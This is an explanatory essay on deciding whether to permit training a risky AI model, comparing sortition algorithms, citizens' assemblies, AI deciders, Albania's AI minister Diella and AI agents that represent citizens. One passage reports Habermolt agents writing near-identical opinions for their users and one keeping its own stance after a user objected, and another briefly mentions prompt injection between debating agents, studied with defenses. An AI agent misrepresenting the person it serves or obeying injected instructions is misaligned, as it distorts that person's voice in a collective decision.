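LEXIMIN can make lying even more rewarding. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. If a rare combination of traits is needed to get the least-favoured volunteers onto a valid panel, someone who guesses that combination and falsely claims it can guarantee themselves a seat. An employee of the company seeking permission would have a strong reason to try. An alternative, MINIMAX, keeps the highest chance as low as possible but often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

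Baharav and Flanigan proposed a compromise, GOLDILOCKS, which in its main version minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

On seven of nine real pools, GOLDILOCKS's lowest and highest chances of selection were both within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve. This slightly overstates its performance, because in four of the nine pools the quotas forced at least one person onto every panel, so all the algorithms tied on the highest chance. In the pool where the algorithms differed most, LEXIMIN's highest chance was 3.5 times the best possible, and GOLDILOCKS's was 1.4 times. Organisers told the two researchers that people who lie usually claim to belong to a marginalised group, since such claims are hard to check.

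The organisers could also cheat. For an assembly in Michigan, they guarded against this by turning LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drawing the three digits live with lottery machines. Volunteers could count how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 60 of them knew they had a 6% chance of being selected. Baharav and Flanigan found that turning GOLDILOCKS's lottery into such a list hardly changed the volunteers' highest and lowest chances of selection. A public draw shows that nobody swapped the panel for a more convenient one, but people who distrust the organisers would still need to examine the quotas.

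### Equal chances, tied fates

Each person's chance of selection can be the same under two lotteries that produce very different panels. In the example, organisers could divide the eight graduates into four fixed pairs and draw one pair to join the two non-graduates, which would give each graduate a 25% chance. They could also draw from all 28 possible pairs. Each graduate is in seven of those, so the chance is again 25%.

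But with fixed pairs, partners always serve together and never with any other graduate. Suppose four of the graduates have worked in the technology industry, and there is no quota for that. If these four are paired with each other, the panel will have either two technology workers or none. In a draw from all 28 possible pairs, 16 pairs (57%) would include exactly one technology worker.

LEXIMIN and GOLDILOCKS both produce lotteries over relatively few panels, so they can link people's chances of selection in this way. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm, MAXENTROPY, that gives every valid panel the same probability. A simple way to do this is to draw k volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again if the draw breaks any of them, but that could take practically forever. MAXENTROPY instead counts the ways to complete a partial panel and adds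 people with probabilities proportional to those counts. It uses trial and error only for the quotas that are too complicated to include in the count. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases, and the eight failures all had quotas on at least eight kinds of trait.

The table gives the main comparisons, averaged over 47 real pools (39 for the variety score). The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same chance of being selected, and it rises as the chances become more unequal. The variety score is higher when a panel contains more distinct combinations of traits.

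| Algorithm | Lowest chance | Highest chance | Gini coefficient | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 | 0.908 |
| MAXENTROPY | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 | 0.914 |
| GOLDILOCKS | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 | 0.830 |
| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 | 0.823 |

MAXENTROPY's panels were more varied than LEXIMIN's, but its least-favoured volunteers had less than half the chance of being selected that LEXIMIN's had. De Azevedo and Gölz also left out one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked whether the panels met them anyway. In many cases, the few panels in LEXIMIN's lottery all broke the omitted quotas, much as the fixed pairs could never supply exactly one technology worker. This matters because organisers can't set a quota for every trait that might turn out to be relevant.

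A second algorithm, FAIRMAXENTROPY, gets most of both benefits. It targets LEXIMIN's selection probabilities but otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. Its variety score was 0.910, so LEXIMIN's low score seems to come from using so few panels rather than from equalizing people's chances. With that target, FAIRMAXENTROPY solved only 48 of the 86 cases, but where it works, it looks like the best choice for a panel that many people will have reasons to distrust.

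### Who turns up, and how many

A balanced panel can become skewed if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined records from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with little education and people without permanent housing were more likely to drop out. Their method uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, then chooses the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes allowing for dropouts in the original draw instead of choosing reserves. Neither method could help the panel in the example if it lost a non-graduate, because the pool has no others.

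Nine seats are also too few for a panel meant to resemble a country. Even if everyone invited agreed to serve, a group that made up a tenth of the population would have nobody on the panel in 39% of draws (0.9⁹). If 60% of the public would refuse permission for the training after hearing the evidence, a random panel of nine would still have a majority for granting it about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. The ten panels in Flanigan and colleagues' study had between 20 and 170 members, and the panel for the training decision should probably be in the upper half of that range.

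### What the organisers still choose

Someone has to set the quotas, and small changes to them can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose the organisers of the four-person panel require only one non-graduate instead of two, but still allow two. LEXIMIN would always choose one, because giving a third seat to a graduate raises the graduates' chance of selection, the lowest in the pool, from 25% to 37.5%. MAXENTROPY would choose only one non-graduate 80% of the time, because 112 of the 140 valid panels have only one. With either algorithm, the looser quota would usually cut non-graduates, who are half the population, from half the seats to a quarter.

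Organisers also decide which traits get quotas. For the training panel, they could ask volunteers whether they think AI is developing too fast, and choose a panel whose answers match the public's. Without this quota, the panel might consist mostly of enthusiasts or of people who already want a ban. But the organisers would then have to defend how they worded the question and how they estimated public opinion.

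The other choices concern what happens after the draw. For *The Oasis and the Mirage*, Pénigaud de Mourgues observed two prominent French assemblies, including the Citizens' Convention on Climate. Members rarely questioned their mandate and were very willing to go along with the organisers. The information they received shaped their judgements more than their discussions did, so whoever picked the experts had a lot of influence. The facilitators, who ran the discussions, were the "true 'masterminds'" and worked with few checks. Most members seemed unaware of how much the assemblies' organisation shaped their work.

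A company that couldn't choose a single member of the panel could still try to influence the question, the witness list or the choice of facilitators. The law could let the company and its critics each name some of the experts, as the two sides in arbitration each name an arbitrator. It could also require organisers to publish the quotas before they send any invitation letters, and take the choice of question away from politicians. In East Belgium, a permanent citizens' council can set the agenda.

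### Should a body drawn by lot have the final say?

Most assemblies only advise, but the philosopher Alexander Guerrero would let bodies chosen by lot make laws. Greene (2026), reviewing Guerrero's book *Lottocracy*, describes a system of 20 legislatures, each with 450 members and a single subject, such as health care or trade.

Guerrero's case rests partly on the danger that wealthy interests will capture politicians. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) explains the argument that buying influence over a politician is worthwhile because voters can't follow every complicated issue and the politician may hold power for many years. Someone drawn by lot is a much worse investment, with only a small say on one subject for a short term. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers replied that the wealthy could fund the experts instead, and that inexperienced members might be easier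 to mislead. That is a serious problem for the training decision, because many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives two other reasons for favouring bodies chosen by lot. She argues that a lottery gives people a more equal chance to represent others, regardless of wealth or connections, and that a group with varied ways of thinking is better at solving problems. If she is right about varied groups, a selection algorithm's variety score matters for the quality of the decision as well as for fairness.

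The best-known objection is the philosopher Cristina Lafont's argument that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few who were drawn. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defines blind deference as deferring to someone without any reason to expect them to decide as you would have if you had thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about tax and votes for a party that shares their values does not.

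*Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, quotes Lafont's complaint that other citizens would have "no formal tools of holding them accountable". The post's title is unfair to her, because she thinks deferring to whatever a majority of all citizens decides is equally blind.

Other citizens would not have authorised the people drawn, and Lafont doesn't think it would be enough if they had. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge seems to hold that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise a body and can withdraw the authority later. Lafont replies that people who authorised a dictator on those terms would not be living in a democracy. She also doesn't think it helps if the decisions are likely to be correct, because a correct decision could still conflict with a citizen's own values. The same reasoning would apply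 to an AI that people obeyed because it was usually right.

Robert Goodin, another political theorist, challenged Lafont with the case of someone who defers to majorities because majority rule gets people their own way most often. Lafont accepts that this person would not defer blindly, which seems to weaken her objection to large panels. If a panel really resembles the public and 80% of its members refuse permission after hearing the evidence, a citizen who has no view on AI has some reason to expect that they would have refused too. Lafont says that citizens have no more reason to think the majority of a panel shares their values than to think the minority does. That is true of people who know that their values are unusual, and of everyone if the panel is badly skewed. For other citizens, how blindly they would defer seems to depend on how well the organisers ran the draw.

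In *Empowered Mini-Publics*, Lee (2024) replied to Lafont that people who serve on a panel with binding powers remain ordinary and accountable citizens, and that Lafont's own proposals fail her test. Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks such a panel would have to win the public's consent by justifying its decisions, since nobody would accept "You must obey me, because I am like you" as an argument. But the French members he observed often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds, and most said they represented only themselves or people like them. He also warns that nobody knows how a friendly advisory assembly would behave once its decisions were binding and powerful interests were trying to influence it.

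Guerrero answers the complaint that lotteries deprive people of a say. In his system, a person would have roughly a 12% chance of serving in their lifetime, which he considers more meaningful than the tiny chance that one vote will decide an election. Greene objects that voting also lets people express anger and gives mass movements an outlet.

Slater's objection bears more directly on AI deciders. He imagines an AI called Landru that studies everyone's wishes and writes better laws than politicians do. If good government and responsiveness to public opinion were all that mattered, the argument for Guerrero's legislatures would support Landru too, perhaps more strongly. Slater thinks both would lack the public's authorisation. He compares them to an assistant who orders the furniture their employer would have chosen, but without asking. He would let either propose decisions for the community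 to authorise, perhaps by a vote, as long as people can understand what they are authorising.

Lafont also sees a role for assemblies that help the public decide. In their 2024 book *The Lottocratic Mentality*, she and Nadia Urbinati propose a process in which citizens start ballot measures, a panel drawn by lot selects and amends them, and everyone votes on the result.

### Abortion in Ireland and climate in France

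Ireland has used an assembly in much this way. Its Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Supporters of sortition often cite the case, but it is weak evidence for giving panels the final say, because voters could have rejected the assembly's advice.

The French climate convention went worse for its members. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The convention delivered 149 proposals in 2020. Macron rejected three, and the government later weakened or dropped many of the others. A planned referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. At their last session, in 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

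Macron's promise had no legal force, so the convention could not hold him to it. The law that created a training panel would have to specify what happens to the panel's verdict, including who can overrule it and the deadline for responding. A referendum on every application to train a model would be too slow. Instead, an assembly could propose a maximum acceptable risk, and voters could approve it once for all applications. But a vote in one country would give no say to people elsewhere who face the same risk.

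## Who chooses the AI and its instructions?

If parliament gave the training decision to an AI, nobody would have to appoint or draw nine members, but people would still make many choices that shape the AI's answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages of building an AI system and notes that a small number of decision-makers currently settle many of the important questions. The first stage is deciding whether to use AI for the job at all. If a government decides to use it, at least seven more choices follow.

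### The choices behind one ruling

1. The government picks a developer, usually through a tender. Outsiders can see which company won, and a properly run tender should also show why.
2. The developer's staff choose the training data. Millions of people may have written it, but a few people normally decide how to collect and select it. Outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind a leading model.
3. The developer writes the specification. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can read it, but outsiders can't see whether the training followed it. They can only test how the finished model behaves.
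4. The developer decides which versions of the model to offer and when to retire them, and the government picks one. If the model is free to download, outsiders can run the same version themselves. If it runs only on the developer's computers, they have to trust the developer about which version gave the ruling.
5. Officials write the instructions for the case, such as an order to apply the legal limit on risk. This is the easiest choice to check, provided that the officials publish what they wrote.
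6. Officials also decide which evidence the AI receives, although much of it would come from the company seeking permission. Outsiders can study whatever the government publishes. They are unlikely to notice a bad test result that the company never handed over.
7. Whoever operates the system can run it again, replace it or ignore its answer. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens unless someone other than the operator keeps the records.

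Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an official who can rerun the system may be able to get the answer they want. Suppose the AI would grant permission in only 5% of runs, and an official who favours the company keeps asking. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The official could then publish only an approval, with the AI's reasons for it. This would be harder to hide with a human panel, because its members would know they had been made to vote 20 times.

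### Five models and one broken contract

The choice of model can decide the outcome even when every candidate model understands the facts. In *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner summarises a 2025 experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five leading models. The models advised on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. For example, a supplier might have promised goods to one customer and then received a better offer from another.

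Legal scholars have argued for more than a century about whether breaking a contract is wrong. The judge Richard Posner described a contract as an option to perform or pay, so on his view breaking it is not wrongful. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks a deliberate breach wrongs the other person in a way that money alone can't put right.

In the baseline cases, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time, Google's Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that a breach made economic sense from about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Rizner suggests that the models may have had different norms built in. If so, a business that switched models would have changed its position on a moral question, perhaps without realizing that the switch involved one.

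The wording of the instructions also changed the models' advice, but not in a consistent direction. When the researchers told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 advised a breach more often, by 24.4 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often, by 21 points. GPT-5 advised a breach 100% of the time either way. Adding a clause that fixed in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract raised the rate of advice to breach by 8.9 points on average, and by more than 18 points for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. People in earlier experiments reacted to these clauses in the same way.

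The experiment covered private contracts, and its exact percentages are out of date because developers have since replaced all five models. The gap might also be smaller on a question that divides lawyers less, but the training decision is divisive too. GPT-5's results show that consistency doesn't make a model neutral. It followed the law in every case when Posner and Saran compared it with judges, and in this experiment it consistently took one side of an old dispute.

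A president who wants the training to go ahead has to guess how nine human appointees will vote, but can test an AI before choosing it. The president's staff could run the company's application through every model on the market, pick one that approves it, and claim they chose it for its security. They couldn't secretly test human candidates this way, because the candidates would remember being asked.

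Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, recommends that lawyers disclose which models and instructions they use and check important advice against several systems. Parties to a contract who expect to rely on AI could also name a "model of record" in advance. A law on training could likewise fix the model and its instructions before any company applied. Legislators could still test the candidates on the kind of application they expected, but would find it harder to tailor the choice to one company. The law would also have to specify who picks the replacement when the developer retires the model.

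### Follow the law or do justice?

Whoever writes the instructions for a case may have as much influence as whoever picks the model. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which a legal rule could conflict with the fairest result.

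The humans balanced law and justice, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider how sympathetic the parties were or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

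Suppose the law forbids training an AI model when the chance that it will escape exceeds one per cent, and an applicant's model is just above the limit but could speed up the search for a cancer drug. An AI instructed to apply the law would probably refuse the application. If instructed to do what is just, the same AI might approve it, and might ignore the limit in the next case too. The official who chose the instructions would therefore have largely decided the case. A panel of nine people would probably weigh the limit against the drug whatever instructions they received.

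One compromise is to tell the AI to follow the law unless the result would be seriously unjust. That might work, especially with newer models than the three that Katz and Zamir tested. But someone would have to test it on a range of cases first, because the models didn't respond to other prompts as people do. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents affected people's answers but made little difference to the models'. Courts rely on precedents and written reasons to constrain judges, so a legislature that copied these safeguards for an AI could get much less from them than expected.

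The models' answers also varied much less than the humans'. This is mostly an advantage, since two companies with the same evidence should get the same ruling. It also makes the official's 20 attempts less likely to succeed, unless the official changes the wording between them. But a consistent AI repeats a mistake in its instructions in every case. A few human judges would probably depart from a bad instruction, and their disagreement would alert lawmakers to the problem.

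### Asking the public what the AI should value

Several developers have let members of the public influence how their models behave. The best-known early case is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot online and voted on one another's proposals. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they did not meet to hear experts or discuss their disagreements.

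According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic removed duplicates from the results, altered the principles slightly, and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model that it released. Anthropic therefore kept the final say, and the public's contribution to the released model was small.

OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid outside teams to experiment with public input. In 2025 the company also asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, compared their preferences with its own specification, and changed some passages. OpenAI decided which changes to make. Meta and Google DeepMind have also tried public input. Ovadya and colleagues call the early efforts imperfect but think companies are learning from them how to run such processes.

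A specification written this way would leave much of the training decision open. A thousand people might agree that an AI should avoid catastrophic risks and support medical progress, but that doesn't determine what it should do when the two conflict. It is also unclear which public to ask, since people outside the country that wrote the rules would face the risk too.

The specification is also only one of the seven choices. Bachmann and colleagues argue that affected people should have some influence at every stage, from collecting the data to setting the goals of training. They accept that most people have no view on a model's technical design. But people may care about its consequences, such as how well anyone can explain the model's answers, and advocacy groups or regulators with the right expertise could speak for them. Some groups may also deserve more weight at certain stages. For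 example, a group at special risk from an escaped model might deserve extra weight in setting the goals of training. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should settle those weights too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override what people want.

They propose treating each stage as a voting problem and using the mathematical theory of voting to judge whether a method of combining people's preferences is fair. They do not test any of the methods on a real developer. The public might have little patience for voting on training data, in which case the groups with the time to take part would dominate.

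### How much power does the public get?

A company that invites public input may be asking for advice or giving up control. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six "Democracy Levels", inspired by the scale used for self-driving cars. The levels measure how much power over a given subject has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company can still do |
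|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | Choose the question, and interpret the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes complete rules that take effect by default | Amend or veto them, using a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Writes binding rules | Choose when to start a process and what it covers, but not veto the result |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model, and is binding | Set the conditions and the subject in advance |
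| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Nothing within that subject |

By these definitions, Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's 2025 exercise were both at level 1. A company can be at different levels for different subjects. It might keep a veto over rules on releasing models while accepting binding rules on the specification. It can also transfer power for a limited time, for instance by making the public's rules binding for two years.

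A higher level isn't always better. If the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed, binding rules would lock in their mistakes. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, including whether people deliberate and whether it can withstand manipulation. They ask whether the public knows about and accepts the process, and whether the company can bind itself, technically or legally. That last condition is hard to meet with a promise alone, as the members of the French climate convention discovered.

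The framework is a proposal, and several of its authors have worked for organisations that promote or run such processes, or for Meta. They argue that sharing power would hurt a company less than reacting to regulation or losing the public's trust. That may be true for rules about how a chatbot discusses politics, but it seems less likely for the training decision, where a binding refusal could make a company lose its lead over its rivals.

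A company can also give up less control than its level suggests. It could accept level 5 for the specification but keep control of the training data and the choice of versions. The AI that ruled on training would then have a democratic specification, but outsiders would have to take the company's word that the AI followed it. Officials would also still write the instructions for each case, so they could tell the AI to apply the letter of the law, which would keep most of the public's principles from affecting its decisions. A law could put all these choices at the same level, but it would need a body with the power to inspect the developer, which raises the question of who chooses that body.

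### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to name an AI system as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama put the system, called Diella, in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts and said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Using AI for procurement is tempting because officials can make money by choosing between companies dishonestly.

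Diella's legal position was much weaker than the title of minister suggests. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Legally, then, he held whatever authority Diella had. This gave voters a person to blame, but it also put a system meant to police government spending under the control of the head of the government.

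*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. AKSHI runs those services, manages the state's databases, handles procurement for digital infrastructure and answers to the prime minister. One politician and an agency under him therefore made most of the choices behind Diella, though Microsoft and OpenAI had already made others when they built the underlying technology.

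Outsiders could check very little of this. A month after the appointment, DW found that the government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, called it "just a chatbot". According to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026, and there was no public evidence that it had made any decisions by itself.

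Anila Bisha, the actor whose face was used for the avatar, sued for €1 million. She had agreed to let the government use her image and voice for the online assistant, but learned from television that she had become the face of a minister. The government said her claim had no basis.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did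 not include Diella's development.

The case was still open in November. The former director had to report to the police twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The Supreme Court had earlier released her from house arrest after an appeal.

This case is better evidence about the people around an AI than about whether an AI would judge tenders well, since there is no sign that Diella judged any. Prosecutors say the suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their complaints about AKSHI's tenders, as Tirana Times reported. If that is true, the suspects controlled what evidence an AI reviewing those tenders would have seen. It would never have received the complaints, and it could have approved the contracts even if it was impossible to bribe.

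The government has continued with the plan. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would begin using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. The next month Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system and said Diella would oversee it, according to 24 Ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The government has also said that people will be able to audit Diella's decisions. For those audits to be useful to a company that loses a tender, the government would have to publish the instructions and evidence given to Diella, and let someone outside AKSHI keep the record of every run.

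## Can AI agents represent people in a collective decision?

A government could give each person an AI representative instead of relying on one AI or a small panel. These agents would debate the company's application to train its model and agree on an answer, so millions of people could take part in a decision that few of them have time to study. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea to César Hidalgo, who proposed in 2018 that software agents could help citizens decide on individual policies instead of choosing between whole party programmes.

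### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine was an earlier step in this direction. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The participants stayed involved throughout, answering questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The machine uses one language model to write many possible group statements from the members' opinions, and another to predict how each member would rank them. It treats these predictions as votes in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting their support. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine uses their criticisms to write new statements. Its predictions affect which statements the members see, but the members make the final choice.

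In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator, and the others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so an experienced mediator might have done better.

Tessler and his co-authors also measured how united each group was, as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split 80–20 would score 60, and an evenly split group would score 0. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

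Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% in its revised ones. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

### Habermolt

The Habermas Machine still requires people to spend time writing, ranking and criticising. Habermolt, a public website whose developers include one of the machine's creators, lets agents do this while their users are away. The developers' paper, *Habermolt*, reports that by May 2026 the site had 159 agents and users had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, mostly through their agents.

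An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's values. It periodically checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes to be sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The agents choose the winning statement by ranked vote. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one action that may have misrepresented them.

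The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. When agents wrote from their notes alone, opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. After an interview on the specific topic, the average was 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Some of the similarity may be real agreement among users, but 36 people would be very unlikely to choose the same four opening words. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

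Only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at what their agents wrote. Those who did make revisions often toned down claims that were too strong, such as by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." Another objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

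A correction can update the agent's notes and so change what it writes in future, but it doesn't fix similar opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. An agent that submits many opinions could therefore leave its user with dozens of old mistakes to find.

The winning statements were also vague. AI judges rated Habermolt's voting method best of ten at producing statements that matched the agents' profiles and opinions, but gave those statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. In the training decision, every agent might support a statement about developing AI responsibly, but the government still wouldn't know whether to grant permission. A yes-or-no vote would avoid that problem.

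### Agents that argue with one another

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents debate directly. Each agent interviewed the person it represented, then sent one message per round, while a separate AI drafted and revised the policy.

The first test used simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for large teams of AI agents, 90% of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy. But 69% also found it in the policy of a group they hadn't belonged to. Most groups had adopted the same popular rules, such as requiring human approval for some actions, so the test provided little evidence about whether the agents had represented anyone in particular.

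The researchers therefore asked agents to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They measured success as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the budget a person wanted and the group's budget. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave 25 to each priority, the differences would add up to 15 + 5 + 5 + 15 = 40 and the score would be 80. Because a group that ignored everyone and split the money equally could score quite well, a better test is to compare the score for a person's own group with the scores for other groups. In 6,000 discussions among agents running on Google's Gemini models, the average score was 75.0 for a simulated person's own group and 68.8 for other groups on the same topic, so having an agent in the group raised the score by about six points.

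However, some agents had more influence than others. Agents pulled the budget further towards their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated their preferences in numbers. Speaking last rather than first in each round was worth 1.75 points, more than a quarter of the benefit of having an agent at all. In a separate experiment with five companies' models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Giving each person an agent would therefore not guarantee equal influence, especially if some people could afford better models or knew which instructions worked. Limits on message length and a random speaking order would remove some of these advantages.

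An attacker could also hide instructions for the other agents in a message (prompt injection). Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI-written group statements and tested defenses against them.

Anthis and his co-authors then had 746 Americans each try three methods: speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated the first two methods about equally fair. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". The other members of every group were simulated, so no participant's agent had to argue for them against real people with opposing interests.

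### How well can agents predict people's views?

People may like an agent that represents them badly, especially if they haven't thought much about the question. A stricter test is to have the agent answer questions without seeing its user's answers, then compare the two sets of answers.

Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues studied 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. They trained language models on data from half of the participants and had the models predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for college-educated people than for those without a college education. The models are now old,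 but newer ones have some of the same weaknesses.

In one set of studies, detailed information about a person barely improved an AI's predictions of their answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins", AI copies of real people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of accuracy that counts an answer of 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale as 83% accurate. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and income, scored 74.6%. A model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

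The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins perfectly matched who scored higher or lower than others. Twins given only demographic facts did worse, at 0.145. The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. An earlier study that built twins from two-hour interviews reported better results, but Peng and his co-authors point out that its data aren't public.

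An agent's mistakes can also distort the result for a whole group. Suppose 50 of 100 men voted Democratic, and a model predicts 85 of the 100 votes correctly. If it mistakes 12 Democrats for Republicans but only three Republicans for Democrats, it will count 41 Democratic votes instead of 50. If its mistakes were evenly divided between the parties, they would cancel out.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors of this kind when two models predicted how people in American election surveys voted. Both models predicted about 85% of the 2020 votes correctly. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted Democratic share was above (+) or below (−) the share that each group reported.

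| Group | Model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men | Llama 3.1 8B | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Women | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| High school education or less | Llama 3.1 8B | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Among racial groups, the largest error in 2020 was for Native Americans. Both models overestimated their Democratic share by about 14 points, although the survey included only 89 of them. For Black voters, both models were within one point. Running the models several times didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of people.

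Attempts to make the predictions fairer had mixed results. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%, but leaving out race made its estimate for Black voters 18.5 points too low. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial community, its error for Native Americans rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

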